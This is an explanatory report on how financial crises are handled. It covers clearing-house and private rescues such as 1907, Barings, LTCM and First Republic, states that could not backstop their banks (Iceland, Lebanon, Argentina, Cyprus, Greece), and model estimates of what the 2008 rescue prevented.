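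### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Congress has recently added reporting requirements without changing who can authorize a rescue. The housing law of 11 July 2026 requires a failed bank's regulator to report to Congress within 90 days when officials use the systemic risk exception. The report must cover mismanagement at the bank and the supervisors' own shortcomings (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, *Congress Passes 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, 2026). The law also widens GAO's review. It did not amend section 13(3), judging by the list of affected statutes in GovInfo's *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026).

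Other proposals would widen the FDIC's powers. A draft bill by the Republican Andy Barr, published by the House Financial Services Committee (2026), would let the agency insure business accounts that pay little or no interest at every insured bank for six months, with one extension of three months. The Treasury secretary would decide after consulting the president, set a maximum cost, and testify to Congress within 30 days. This would bring back part of the 2008 guarantee without requiring a vote first.

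The House also passed a banking bill on 21 July 2026 that included another exception to the least-cost rule. The vote was 270 to 155, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House passes Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026). An earlier stand-alone version, the *Least Cost Exception Act* (2025), was meant to stop the largest banks from growing by buying failed ones. Selling to a giant bank is sometimes cheapest for the FDIC, so this exception would let the agency accept a higher cost to sell to a smaller one.

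### The European rule that creditors pay first

The European Union went further than the United States in requiring creditors by law to bear losses. Its Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 generally requires shareholders and creditors to absorb losses equal to at least 8% of a failing bank's total liabilities and capital before a rescue fund financed by other banks can contribute. At a bank with €100 of liabilities and capital, including €5 from shareholders, the shareholders would lose their €5 and creditors at least €3. Direct state support comes only after the fund's contribution. Deposits of up to €100,000 are exempt from losses.

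In June 2017 Spain's Banco Popular failed under these rules. Its shareholders and junior bondholders lost everything, a rival bought it for €1, and the state paid nothing. Later that month, two banks failed in the Veneto region of Italy. The European authorities decided that they were not important enough for the EU procedure, which would have made their creditors pay before the state could. The two banks therefore fell under Italian insolvency law, and Italy could spend public money on them. It paid the bank Intesa Sanpaolo about €4.8 billion to take over their good business and offered up to €12 billion in guarantees. Junior bondholders took losses, but senior bondholders lost nothing.

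## Can private firms rescue a financial system without a state lender?

When no public money is available, a failing firm's creditors and rivals may rescue it themselves. Before the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, American banks had to rely on one another in this way, mainly through clearing houses. These were associations of city banks whose members met each day to settle the cheques their customers had written.

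### How a clearing house lent in a panic

The example bank from earlier sections has 100 deposits of $1, $25 in cash, and loans that should repay $80. Suppose its customers move $60 to other banks in the city by cheque. The bank now owes those banks $60 in cash, which it doesn't have. Moen and Tallman (2013), in *Close but not a Central Bank*, describe how a member of the New York Clearing House could pay with loan certificates instead:

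1. The bank pledged assets to a committee of bankers, which usually issued certificates for 75% of their value. For loans valued at $80, that comes to $60.
2. The bank used the certificates to pay the other members, who had to accept them in place of cash.
3. The bank paid 6% interest a year to whichever members held its certificates.
4. After the panic, the bank redeemed the certificates and took back its assets. If it could not, all the members shared any loss in proportion to their capital.

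If the example bank failed and its loans brought in only $50, the members would lose $10 between them. A member with a fifth of their combined capital would pay $2 of that.

The certificates let the bank keep its $25 for depositors who wanted notes and coins. They would not have helped if 60 depositors had asked for cash, because New York's certificates circulated only among member banks. The clearing house had no money of its own to lend and could not create any. Hoag, in *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913*, therefore likens the certificates to loans between the members.

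### Why banks hid their figures and stopped paying cash

In normal times the New York Clearing House published figures for each member every week. During panics it published only the totals, so that depositors could not pick out the weakest bank and run on it. The secrecy worked well alongside the certificates, which already made every member liable for part of the others' losses.

In the worst panics the banks also stopped letting customers freely withdraw cash, though customers could still pay each other by cheque. In 1907 people who needed cash paid a premium of up to about 4% for it. This made it profitable to ship gold from abroad, which added to the banks' reserves. In *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (2016), Gary Gorton and Ellis Tallman treat the premium as a measure of how far people doubted the clearing house as a whole. They argue that confidence had returned once the premium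 fell to zero.

Economists disagree about whether suspension helped. O. M. W. Sprague, who studied these panics at the time, thought it was unnecessary and usually increased the alarm. Friedman and Schwartz considered it a reasonable way to stop banks from running out of cash.

| Panic | Certificates issued in New York | Members that borrowed | Withdrawals suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | $25.8 million | 53% | yes |
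| 1884 | $24.9 million | 31% | no |
| 1890 | $16.6 million | 36% | no |
| 1893 | $41.5 million | 54% | yes |
| 1907 | $100.9 million | 55% | yes |

The historian Elmus Wicker counts the clearing house's interventions in 1884 and 1890 as successes. In 1884 the run centred on the Metropolitan National Bank, which took a third of all the certificates the clearing house issued, an amount worth three times the bank's cash. The bank closed for good that November, and the clearing house needed almost two years to settle its debts, but the panic did not spread. The success of 1890 owed a lot to the US Treasury, which had put far more money into the market in August and September than the clearing house issued in certificates in November.

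Moen and Tallman checked the clearing house's records and found that little more than half of its members ever took certificates in a panic. James Cannon, a New York banker, had written in 1910 that nearly all members used to take them whether they needed them or not, which freed cash for everyone else. In 1907 the banks that owed the most to other members tended to borrow the most, so they were probably meeting their own needs, and nobody could make a bank with plenty of cash borrow to help the others.

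### The panic of 1907

New York's trust companies took deposits much as banks did but held only about 5% of them in cash, compared with 25% at national banks. Most did not belong to the clearing house. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York Fed blog, likens them to the lightly regulated "shadow banks" of 2008.

The panic began in October 1907 after two speculators, F. Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse, failed to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors ran on banks connected with the two men. Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907* describes how the clearing house examined those that were its members, declared them solvent, forced out their managers and lent to them. The runs on these banks stopped.

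The next run hit the Knickerbocker Trust, whose president was an associate of Morse. On 21 October the clearing house refused to help because Knickerbocker was not a member. The financier J. P. Morgan sent Benjamin Strong, a young banker, to inspect its books. Strong could not tell in time whether it was solvent, so Morgan refused too. Knickerbocker closed the next day after paying out nearly $8 million.

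Runs then spread to other trusts, and Morgan changed his mind. He and the clearing house banks lent to the Trust Company of America, which lost deposits for two more weeks. Trusts had also made the short-term loans that stockbrokers needed to trade. As this credit shrank, the interest rate on overnight loans to brokers rose from 9.5% to 100% in two days. On 24 October Morgan raised more than $20 million from the city's banks within minutes to keep the stock exchange open. In early November he locked the heads of the trust companies in his library until they agreed to lend to the weaker trusts (Sheng, 2025).

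Public money also supported Morgan's efforts. In the last third of October, Treasury Secretary George Cortelyou deposited nearly $38 million in New York's national banks, which could lend it out. By mid-November the Treasury had only about $5 million of working cash left, so it could do little more.

The clearing house did not issue loan certificates until 26 October, four days after Knickerbocker closed, and its members suspended withdrawals the same day. Sprague believed issuing the certificates at once would have made the suspension unnecessary. Morgan had resisted issuing them because he feared depositors would take them as a sign of weakness, much as banks later feared being seen borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window.

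The trusts lost more than 36% of their deposits between August and December, while deposits at New York's national banks grew. Sheng reports that clearing houses in 73 cities partly suspended cash payments. Moen and Tallman say that industrial output fell by 17% in 1908 and the whole economy shrank by 12%. A recession had already begun, so the panic did not cause all of the decline. The figures for the period are also rough. In an earlier paper, Moen and Tallman (1999) described the fall in output as milder than in other panics of the era.

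### Barings in 1890

Baring Brothers, a leading London merchant bank, had capital of £4 million and held £8.3 million of Argentine securities when Argentina fell into a debt crisis. If those securities had lost half their value, Barings would have been insolvent. *Rescuing a SIFI, Halting a Panic* (White, 2016) describes how the Bank of England and the City's bankers rescued Barings within about a week in November 1890.

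The Bank of England lent Barings £7.5 million to pay its debts. Other banks promised to share any losses for four years through a guarantee fund that reached £17.1 million. The bankers then put the profitable trade business into a new company and left the Argentine securities in the old one. Barings' partners had unlimited liability, so they had to sell their country estates and the contents of their houses. The sales covered most of the losses, and the other banks never had to pay. Even if every Argentine security had become worthless, the loss beyond Barings' capital would have been £4.3 million, only a quarter of the fund.

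The rescue followed a French model from 1889, when the Banque de France lent to the Comptoir d'Escompte, a bank brought down by copper speculation. *Floating a "Lifeboat"* (Hautcoeur, Riva and White, 2014) describes how the Banque protected itself by obtaining from other banks a guarantee that penalized those involved in the speculation.

The Barings rescue was only partly private, because the Bank of England supplied the cash, although private firms took most of the risk. The Bank's gold reserve had fallen to £10.8 million, so it first obtained £3 million of gold from the Banque de France and £1.5 million from Russia. According to the historian John Clapham, it refused to lend to Barings until the other banks had agreed to cover the losses.

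### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund that bet on small price differences between similar securities. At the end of 1997 it had about $30 of debt for every dollar of capital. In August 1998 Russia stopped paying some of its debts, investors around the world moved money into safer assets, and the fund lost 44% of its value in a month.

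William McDonough, president of the New York Fed, told Congress that he stepped in because a default by LTCM would make its more than 75 trading partners all rush to sell at once (McDonough 1998, *Statement by William J. McDonough*). He said the losses to these firms alone would not have justified his involvement, but he worried that the selling would hit investors with no connection to the fund and stop some credit markets from working for days.

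The New York Fed invited a few of the most exposed firms to a meeting on 22 September, and then a wider group. Fleming and Liu report in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* that the firms argued over how much each should pay. Talks paused the next morning while a group led by the investor Warren Buffett offered to buy the fund, but the offer lapsed at 12:30 p.m. By about 6 p.m. fourteen firms had agreed to put in $3.625 billion for 90% of the fund. They sold most of its holdings and got their money back by the end of 1999.

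McDonough stressed that no official had pressured anyone and that no public money was involved. But the Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times that autumn, which helped markets recover and made the fund's holdings easier to sell.

### First Republic in 2023

After the run on Silicon Valley Bank, customers also rushed to withdraw money from First Republic, a San Francisco bank for wealthy clients. On 16 March 2023 eleven large banks announced that they would place $30 billion in uninsured deposits there. The announcement, published by Bank of America (2023), lists $5 billion from each of the four largest, $2.5 billion each from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and $1 billion each from five others.

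The big banks' $30 billion in deposits was too little to replace what First Republic's customers were withdrawing. The FDIC reports in an internal review that First Republic's deposits fell from $176.4 billion at the end of 2022 to $104.5 billion at the end of March 2023, including the $30 billion. Customers had therefore withdrawn about $102 billion, more than three times what the big banks put in. First Republic relied much more on loans from the Federal Reserve than on the big banks' deposits.

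The deposits slowed the run. But on 24 April First Republic disclosed how much it had lost in deposits, and withdrawals sped up again. Four days later the FDIC downgraded the bank, which in effect ended its access to Federal Reserve loans. Regulators closed it on 1 May.

A deposit is a loan, so it could not repair First Republic's main weakness, a large stock of low-rate mortgages worth much less than their face value. The FDIC later put the loss to its insurance fund at $15.6 billion. If the eleven banks had bought $30 billion of new shares instead, they might have covered that loss, but they would have had to expect to lose about half their money. As depositors, they lost nothing when JPMorgan Chase bought most of First Republic and repaid the other ten banks.

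### When private rescues work

Suppose a firm's collapse would cost each of 14 creditors $400 million, and a rescue would cost each $260 million. They are all better off if they rescue it, but each would do even better if the other 13 paid. With only 14 creditors, everyone can see who is refusing, and the others can threaten to walk out. But a small creditor among hundreds can refuse without putting the rescue at risk. Even in the small group at the New York Fed in 1998, two firms declined to pay, and the rest had to decide whether to go ahead without them.

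Somebody also has to bring the creditors together, because none of them wants to reveal how worried it is. A clearing house had a committee for this, and its members had already agreed how to share losses. The trust companies had no such committee or agreement, and Financial History (2023) notes that Morgan struggled for weeks to organize them into a similar system. The central bank organized the creditors for Barings in 1890 and LTCM in 1998. It could see more of the problem than any single firm, and bankers had good reason to stay on friendly terms with it, even without threats. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, organized the First Republic deposits.

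The creditors must also be able to cap the losses. In February 1995 a trader in Singapore ruined Barings with bets on Japanese shares, and the Bank of England tried to organize another rescue. The Independent reports that the plan failed because nobody could find a way to cap the losses, which would keep growing if Japanese share prices fell. Barings collapsed that weekend, but the rest of the banking system avoided a crisis.

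Private rescuers must be financially sound themselves, which is less likely when the whole system is in trouble. In September 2008 the New York Fed again called together the heads of Wall Street firms, this time to save Lehman Brothers. They were willing to finance some of Lehman's bad assets to help a buyer, but British authorities would not approve a purchase by Barclays in time. By then several of the potential rescuers were also in danger, and Merrill Lynch sold itself to Bank of America the same weekend.

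### Was the private system good enough?

Defenders of the clearing houses can point out that few banks failed under them. About 20 of more than 6,000 national banks failed around the panic of 1907, whereas roughly 9,000 banks of all kinds failed in the Great Depression, when the Federal Reserve existed. However, the economic collapse of the 1930s was also far deeper. Friedman and Schwartz argued that without the Federal Reserve, banks would probably have suspended withdrawals early in the Depression and stopped the panic from spreading. If they are right, a central bank that refuses to lend can be worse than none, because banks stop preparing to help each other.

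American law made the financial system more fragile by restricting bank branches, which left the country with thousands of small banks. Canada had no central bank until 1935, but its few large banks had branches across the country and avoided panics like the American ones. Even so, the Canadian government had to lend banks extra notes in 1907 so they could finance the harvest.

However, counting only failures misses much of the harm. A bank could survive by suspending withdrawals, but its customers might then be unable to pay wages. The clearing houses also protected their own members first, and in 1907 the panic was mainly among non-members. Moen and Tallman argued in 1999 that the movement for a central bank succeeded after 1907, and not after an earlier panic, because New York's leading bankers had seen runs at firms they did not control threaten their own banks. EBSCO's *Panic of 1907*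 notes that many other Americans disliked how much power Morgan had held. He was 70 during the panic and died nine months before Congress created the Federal Reserve in December 1913.

I think the private system mainly lacked a way to create cash, and the events of 1914 support this. In 1908 Congress had passed a temporary law, the Aldrich–Vreeland Act, that let groups of banks pledge assets and receive emergency banknotes, with the members of each group jointly liable. When war broke out in Europe in the summer of 1914, before the Federal Reserve had opened, banks issued nearly $400 million of these notes and avoided a general suspension of withdrawals. The groups worked much like clearing houses, but their notes could go to the public. The New York Stock Exchange also closed for four months, so the notes may not be the only reason banks avoided a suspension.

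## When have state backstops failed, come late or been unaffordable?

The emergency banknotes of 1914 could calm American depositors because the banks owed them dollars. A government has a harder problem if its banks owe foreign currency, or if their losses exceed what it can raise through taxes and borrowing. Other countries can help, but their help may come late or with conditions the government will not accept.

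### Iceland: banks too large to rescue

*Lessons from Iceland*, by Wade and Sigurgeirsdottir, reports that three Icelandic banks expanded their assets from 100% of GDP in 2000 to almost 800% by 2007. At that size, a loss of 5% of the banks' assets would equal almost 40% of a year's GDP.

The banks did much of their business in foreign currency, so they became even larger relative to the economy when the Icelandic króna fell. Suppose their assets were 800% of GDP, with three-quarters of them, or 600% of GDP, in euros and dollars. If the króna lost a quarter of its value, those foreign assets would rise to 800% of GDP and the total to 1,000%. *Lessons from a collapse of a financial system* gives around 1,000% as the actual figure in autumn 2008. The banks' foreign debts grew relative to GDP in the same way, while the government still collected its taxes in krónur.

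Foreign lending to Iceland's three main banks dried up after Lehman Brothers failed. On 29 September 2008 the Icelandic government announced that it would buy 75% of Glitnir, the smallest of the three, for €600 million. This alarmed investors because the state was taking on debts it might not be able to pay. By 9 October all three had collapsed.

Iceland's central bank could create krónur but not the euros, dollars and pounds that the banks owed. The banks could not easily exchange krónur for euros because investors were already selling the currency. Owners of króna bonds worth about 40% of GDP were trying to leave the currency, according to *Restoring Confidence in the Aftermath of Iceland's Financial Crisis*. The central bank's foreign reserves were about half of GDP, or roughly 5% of the banks' combined balance sheet. In September the Federal Reserve had agreed to supply dollars to the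 central banks of Sweden, Norway and Denmark, but not to Iceland's. On 6 October Iceland's central bank lent €500 million to Kaupthing, the largest bank, which failed three days later.

An emergency law in Iceland then put depositors ahead of bondholders, and regulators moved domestic deposits and loans into new banks. Most of the foreign debt stayed with the old banks, so foreign creditors bore most of the losses. The government promised to cover deposits in Iceland without limit, but not those of British and Dutch savers with Icesave, the online accounts of the bank Landsbanki. Britain and the Netherlands compensated these savers and asked Iceland to repay about €4 billion. Icelandic voters twice rejected the repayment terms, and in 2013 a European court ruled that the Icelandic state was not liable. The sale of Landsbanki's assets eventually covered the claims.

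The crisis was expensive for Iceland even though it imposed losses on foreigners. Laeven and Valencia put public spending on the crisis at 37.6% of GDP before recoveries, the same as in Ireland, which had guaranteed nearly everything its banks owed. Iceland spent 24.3% of GDP on recapitalization and also had to cover losses on the central bank's loans to the old banks. It recovered a good part of the money in 2015 and 2016, when the failed banks' estates gave the state assets worth roughly a sixth of GDP in return for permission to take the rest of their money out of the country. Iceland had restricted such transfers since November 2008 and kept most of its restrictions until 2017.

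### Lebanon: a state that owed the banks money

Lebanese banks had placed most of their depositors' dollars with the central bank and the government. The central bank used dollars to hold the Lebanese pound at about 1,500 to the dollar, and it paid high interest to attract more. The central bank and the government would normally rescue the banks, but they were the banks' largest debtors, and when new deposits slowed in 2019, neither could repay.

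Lebanon's banks closed for two weeks in October 2019, as mass protests began. When they reopened, they limited withdrawals and transfers abroad on their own authority, because parliament had passed no law imposing such limits. Each bank could therefore decide which customers could still move money out of the country. Ordinary depositors could mostly withdraw their dollars only as Lebanese pounds, at a rate well below the market rate. The government defaulted on its foreign bonds in March 2020.

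The IMF estimated losses in Lebanon's financial system at about $70 billion, more than 300% of the country's 2022 GDP. The IMF's *Lebanon* (2023) reports that the central bank's foreign reserves, excluding gold, fell from $36 billion before the crisis to about $10 billion in December 2022. The remaining reserves would have covered only about a seventh of the losses. Laeven and Valencia record no guarantee, major nationalization or large asset purchases in Lebanon, and a guarantee would probably not have been credible.

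Inaction made the losses worse for depositors. Lebanon's central bank spent much of its reserves subsidizing imports and supporting the pound, and many borrowers repaid dollar loans cheaply in devalued pounds. By 2023 depositors had in effect lost $10 billion compared with 2020, according to the IMF report described in Arab News' *Lebanon economic crisis worsened by vested interests, IMF says*.

Lebanon's GDP fell from nearly $52 billion in 2019 to a projected $21.8 billion in 2021, the largest fall among 193 countries, according to the World Bank's *Lebanon's Crisis Great Denial in the Deliberate Depression* (2022). Much of that fall reflects the collapse of the pound. After adjusting for prices, the World Bank (2022) later estimated that the economy had shrunk by 37.3% since 2018.

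Depositors in Lebanon still cannot withdraw their money freely. Since 1 December 2026 they have been able to take out $1,200 or $600 a month, depending on which of two central bank schemes covers them (Saida Online, *مصرف لبنان يفاجئ المودعين... زيادات جديدة في السحوبات بالدولار!*, 2026). Only $800 or $400 of that can be in cash, and the rest is for card payments in shops. At $800 a month, someone with $100,000 in the bank would need more than ten years to withdraw it in cash.

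In August 2026 Lebanon's parliament amended a law that lets a commission at the central bank decide which banks to restructure and which to close (Osseiran and Gebeily, 2026, *IMF welcomes Lebanon bank law changes as ‘major step’*). President Joseph Aoun then challenged one of its articles before the Constitutional Council (Fitzgerald, 2026, *IMF to assess potential changes to Lebanon's bank resolution law*).

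A separate bill, drafted by the cabinet, would divide the losses among the state, the central bank, the banks and depositors, and would repay each depositor up to $100,000 over four years (The National, 2026). The IMF said in a statement that it wants shareholders to lose their money before any depositor does (Blominvest Bank, *IMF on Lebanon Respect for International Principles in Bank Restructuring*, 2026). The banks and some political parties oppose the draft, and parliament had not voted on it by mid-November (Naharnet, *IMF says more work needed on Lebanon reforms*, 2026). A small committee was trying to agree on a new text before the end of the year (MTV Lebanon, *قانون الفجوة في عهدة لجنة مصغّرة... فهل تنجح؟*).

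### Argentina: deposits in somebody else's currency

From 1991 Argentine law fixed the peso at one US dollar and required the central bank to hold reserves against the pesos it issued. This ended very high inflation but also encouraged people to save and borrow in dollars. By 2001 more than two-thirds of bank deposits were in dollars. Many people and companies that had borrowed dollars earned only pesos.

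After three years of recession, Argentine savers began to doubt that the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar would last, and they withdrew about a fifth of all deposits during 2001. The central bank's support for the banks reached 22.9% of their deposits and foreign debts, but every peso it lent could end up being exchanged for dollars from its reserves.

At the start of December 2001 Argentina's government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Argentines called this the *corralito*, or little fence. People could still pay by card or cheque, so the limit was hardest on those who relied on cash. A few days later the IMF withheld a loan payment of more than $1 billion because Argentina had missed its budget targets. Riots broke out, dozens of people died, and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on 20 December. After that the government announced what was then the largest default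 by any state, and in January 2002 it gave up the fixed exchange rate.

To protect borrowers from the peso's fall, Argentina's government converted dollar bank loans into pesos at one peso to the dollar. Otherwise, a shopkeeper who owed $10,000 would have owed 35,000 pesos once the dollar cost 3.50. The government converted dollar deposits at 1.40, so a saver with $1,000 got a claim on 1,400 pesos, worth $400 at the new exchange rate. A bank that owed $100 and had lent $100 now owed 140 pesos and could collect only 100. The government gave the banks bonds to fill the gap, although it had just defaulted on its existing ones. The economy shrank by about 11% in 2002 and then recovered quickly.

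Uruguay got dollars in time during its 2002 banking crisis. Its banks held mostly dollar deposits, many of them from Argentines, and had lost almost half of their total deposits by the middle of the year. In August the United States lent Uruguay $1.5 billion for a few days, until IMF money arrived. The government used the dollars to back current and savings accounts at the weakest banks, and it made holders of term deposits at the state-owned banks wait up to three years for their money. Withdrawals eased after the banks reopened. Freezing the term deposits reduced the amount Uruguay needed, which helped keep the loan small enough for outsiders to provide.

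### Creditanstalt: foreign loans that came late

Creditanstalt was Austria's largest bank and owned stakes in much of the country's industry. On 8 May 1931 it told the government that it had lost 140 million schillings, most of its capital. Three days later the public learned of the loss and of a rescue plan for the state, the central bank and the Rothschild family to put in new money, but depositors still rushed to withdraw their money.

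The Austrian central bank lent freely, as Bagehot would have advised. But Austria was on the gold standard, and depositors exchanged the schillings they withdrew for gold and foreign currency. The central bank had to find more reserves or stop lending. At the end of May a group of foreign central banks lent it 100 million schillings, about $14 million, through the Bank for International Settlements, which had been founded the year before as a bank for central banks. Austria used up the money within a week.

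The next loan was held up because France wanted Austria to abandon its planned customs union with Germany, and Austria refused. On 16 June the Bank of England lent 150 million schillings, at first for only a week. Austria gave up the customs union in September and restricted the purchase of foreign currency in October.

A larger and faster loan might have calmed foreign creditors, but it would not have saved Creditanstalt by itself, because the bank's true losses were several times the first figure. By July there were runs in Hungary and Germany too. Historians disagree about how much the Austrian crisis contributed to these runs, since German banks and the German budget were already in trouble.

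### What governments do when they cannot pay

A government that cannot lend or guarantee enough can close the banks for a few days (a bank holiday) or limit withdrawals for longer (a deposit freeze). Both are rare. Laeven and Valencia note that a holiday often comes before a freeze because banks need time to change their computer systems.

A freeze can save a solvent bank at no direct cost to the state. If each of the example bank's 100 depositors can withdraw only 25 cents, the bank can pay them all from its $25 in cash, keep its loans and repay the other $75 next year, when the loans bring in $80. If the bank turns out to be insolvent, a freeze spreads the loss evenly. But companies may fail while they wait for their money, and people who expect a freeze have a strong reason to withdraw before it starts.

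| Country | Banks closed from | Length of closure | Limits on withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 31 December 2001 | 5 days | 12 months |
| Cyprus | 18 March 2013 | 8 days | 14 months |
| Greece | 29 June 2015 | 21 days | 37 months |
| Lebanon | 17 October 2019 | 14 days | still in force in December 2026 |

The closures and the first three freezes are as Laeven and Valencia date them.

Cyprus and Greece used the euro, so their national central banks could make emergency loans only as long as the ECB did not object. Cypriot banks had lost about €4.5 billion on Greek government bonds. In March 2013 the government agreed with its foreign lenders to take 6.75% of insured deposits and 9.9% of larger ones, but parliament rejected the plan. The ECB then set a date for ending emergency loans. Under the final agreement, Cyprus received €10 billion and spared deposits of up to €100,000. It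 closed its second-largest bank, and the largest converted 47.5% of its uninsured deposits into shares. Threatening insured deposits, even for a few days, was a serious mistake, because deposit insurance depends on depositors never doubting that their money is safe.

In Greece, depositors withdrew tens of billions of euros in the first half of 2015, as the government argued with its lenders. The ECB repeatedly raised the limit on emergency lending to replace the money, but stopped on 28 June, after the government called a referendum on the lenders' terms. Greece closed its banks the next day and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. Depositors eventually got their money in full, after a new rescue programme and another recapitalization of the banks.

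### Rescues in poorer countries

These limits affect poorer countries more often. Laeven and Valencia find that low- and middle-income countries tend to rely on central bank loans for much longer before they recapitalize or restructure banks. These countries also use large guarantees less, possibly because of weaker institutions, smaller public budgets and debts in foreign currency. A central bank can lend its own currency without a vote or a bond sale, so loans are often the only support available quickly, even when a bank needs capital.

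In the median banking crisis, poorer countries lost output worth 10.8% of a year's GDP over four years, compared with 31.75% in high-income countries. Laeven and Valencia suggest that rich countries lose more because their financial systems are larger and deeper. Many of the rich countries' crises also date from the global slump of 2008. Poorer countries' lower median loss therefore does not show that weak backstops are harmless.

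### How much of the damage came from the missing backstop?

Lost output was 34.5% of a year's GDP in Iceland, 71% in Argentina and 133.5% in Lebanon. Taking these figures at face value, Iceland's crisis was fairly ordinary for a rich country, even though it let its largest banks default. It kept domestic deposits and payments working, which may have mattered more to the economy than saving the banks' bondholders. But a cheaper krona also helped its exporters, and much of the loss fell on people abroad.

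The measured output loss depends on how fast the economy grew before the crisis. An economy that stops growing for four years loses about 40% of a year's GDP if its trend growth had been 4% a year, but only about 20% if it had been 2%. A boom fed by reckless lending can therefore make the later loss look larger.

A bigger difficulty is that the shock and the state's weakness usually arrive together. Lebanon's government defaulted a few months after the freeze, the pandemic followed, and in August 2020 an explosion destroyed much of Beirut's port. The IMF report quoted in Blominvest Bank's *IMF* also blames political deadlock and vested interests for deepening the crisis. In Argentina, the default and the end of the fixed exchange rate would have hurt the economy even if every bank had been sound. The same problem arises outside banking, as in Puerto Rico, where the government was already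 bankrupt when a hurricane destroyed the power grid in 2017. The Mississippi evidence from 1930 is more convincing because the same panic hit both halves of the state, and the St. Louis Fed could have lent but chose not to.

All of these countries had some help. Iceland borrowed from the IMF and its Nordic neighbours. Lebanon's central bank used up about $26 billion of reserves, and money sent home by Lebanese abroad supported many households. Lebanon's output fell 37% even with this support, so a country without reserves or remittances could do worse.

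## How much worse would financial crises have been without intervention?

Countries that could not pay for a rescue suffered badly, but most also had other troubles, so their losses don't reliably show how much damage a working backstop prevents. Mississippi in 1930 offers a cleaner comparison, though it covers only one farming state. The United States in 2008 had no comparable region without a rescue, so economists have used models to simulate the economy without it, or compared crises across countries and centuries.

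### The American recession with the rescue removed

The most detailed estimate comes from *The Financial Crisis* (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2015), by Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, and Mark Zandi, chief economist of the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics. They used the firm's model of the American economy, a large set of equations that link variables such as interest rates, lending, investment and jobs according to past data. They removed one group of policies at a time, simulated the economy from 2008 to mid-2015, and compared the results with what had happened.

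| Scenario | What is missing | Fall in GDP, peak to trough | Highest unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | nothing | just over 4% | 10% |
| No fiscal stimulus | temporary tax cuts and extra spending | almost 6% | almost 11% |
| No financial measures | emergency loans, bond purchases, guarantees of bank debt, stress tests, public capital | 6.5% | nearly 12.5% |
| Neither | all of these, and the rescue of the carmakers | close to 14% | just under 16% |

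With neither kind of help, the economy shrinks for more than three years and loses over 17 million jobs, about twice the actual number. Wages and prices fall until 2011. The federal deficit peaks at $2.8 trillion, double its actual peak, because the collapsing economy produces so little tax revenue. In mid-2015, GDP is still about $800 billion a year below its actual level.

Even this worst case includes some protection. The Federal Reserve still cuts its ordinary interest rate to zero, and the government still pays more in benefits and collects less in tax as people lose their jobs. Blinder and Zandi do not list ordinary deposit insurance among the missing measures. Their estimate therefore covers only the extraordinary measures of 2008 and 2009, and a country with no backstops at all could do worse.

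### How a bank rescue reaches the rest of the economy

In the model, bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, affects the economy mainly through lending. A bank's capital ratio rises with its profits and falls as it writes off bad loans. Public capital raises the ratio directly. When capital is short, banks tighten their lending standards, which the model measures with a Federal Reserve survey of loan officers. Companies then invest less and people buy fewer homes. Once banks have enough capital, they ease their standards.

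The model also accounts for market fear, measured by an index like the VIX, which uses the prices of share options to estimate how much investors expect share prices to swing. The index rises when banks are short of capital or when many financial firms look likely to fail together. A higher index raises the interest rate banks charge one another for one-month loans, which in turn raises rates on mortgages and company bonds. Emergency loans and guarantees of bank debt lower the same interbank rate. Fear also drives foreign investors into dollars, which makes American exports more expensive. Large increases in fear do disproportionate harm in the model, which is important for the results.

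Blinder and Zandi also ran a simulation that removed only the public capital and the stress tests. In it, banks cut business lending nearly in half by 2011, and GDP that year was about 4% lower than in reality, compared with about 6% lower without any of the financial measures. So roughly two-thirds of the estimated benefit in 2011 came from repairing the banks' capital. This fits the distinction between illiquid and insolvent banks, since loans kept banks open in 2008 but many also needed money to cover losses.

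### Why the separate effects do not add up

Removing only the stimulus adds a little under 2 percentage points to the fall in GDP, and removing only the financial measures adds a little over 2, for a total of about 4. But removing both adds almost 10, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the way the policies interact. The rescue of the carmakers can explain only a small part of the difference. In the appendix's quarterly figures, the fall without financial measures is closer to 7% than to 6.5%, but this hardly changes that 4-point total.

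Blinder and Zandi say the policies reinforced one another. A tax credit for home buyers, for example, raises house prices, which reduces banks' losses on mortgages and lets them lend more. But in their estimates, the financial measures help less when the stimulus is already in place, which is the opposite of what would happen if the policies reinforced one another. Alone, the financial measures reduce the fall from 14% with no policy to almost 6%, a difference of about 8 points. With the stimulus already in place, they reduce it by only a little over 2 points.

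The two policies appear to be partial substitutes. With one in place, adding the other makes only a modest difference, but without either, the damage would have been much greater. This fits a model in which damage grows faster than the shock that causes it, because either policy alone would have kept fear below the level at which it does the most harm.

The value of the bank rescue therefore depends on what else the government would have done. It averted a little over 2 points of lost GDP if Congress would have passed the stimulus anyway, and about 8 if not. The Manhattan Institute's *Breaking down the Blinder/Zandi paper (Part 2)* accepts that the financial rescue may have prevented a depression, but argues that the stimulus deserves little or no credit because most of the spending came after the danger had passed. The order of events supports this argument, but by Blinder and Zandi's figures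 the stimulus still averted nearly 2 points of lost GDP.

### Is the answer built into the model?

Blinder and Zandi published a first version of their estimates in July 2010, and other economists criticized it within days. In *More on the Blinder-Zandi Working Paper on the Crisis* (Economics One), the Stanford economist John Taylor objected that they had reported what one model implied without examining what the policies did. He wrote that older Keynesian models like Zandi's show large effects of government spending, while newer ones show small effects. In the newer models, people who expect higher taxes later tend to spend less now. He also complained that Blinder and Zandi had not published the size or statistical significance of the estimates behind their results for the financial measures.

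Arnold Kling, who had run similar simulations as Blinder's research assistant 35 years earlier, described the usual method on the website Econlib. An economist adjusts the model until it reproduces recent history exactly, then makes up a path for credit markets without the rescue, such as mortgage rates one percentage point higher, and runs the model again. Kling pointed out that the results contained no new evidence and no margin of error, and that anyone could have produced them three years earlier, before the policies existed.

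In 2015 Blinder and Zandi conceded that their estimates of the stimulus's effects did not depend on what happened after it passed. They pointed to later studies that had looked for those effects in the data. They also printed the main financial equations, which partly answers John Taylor's complaint.

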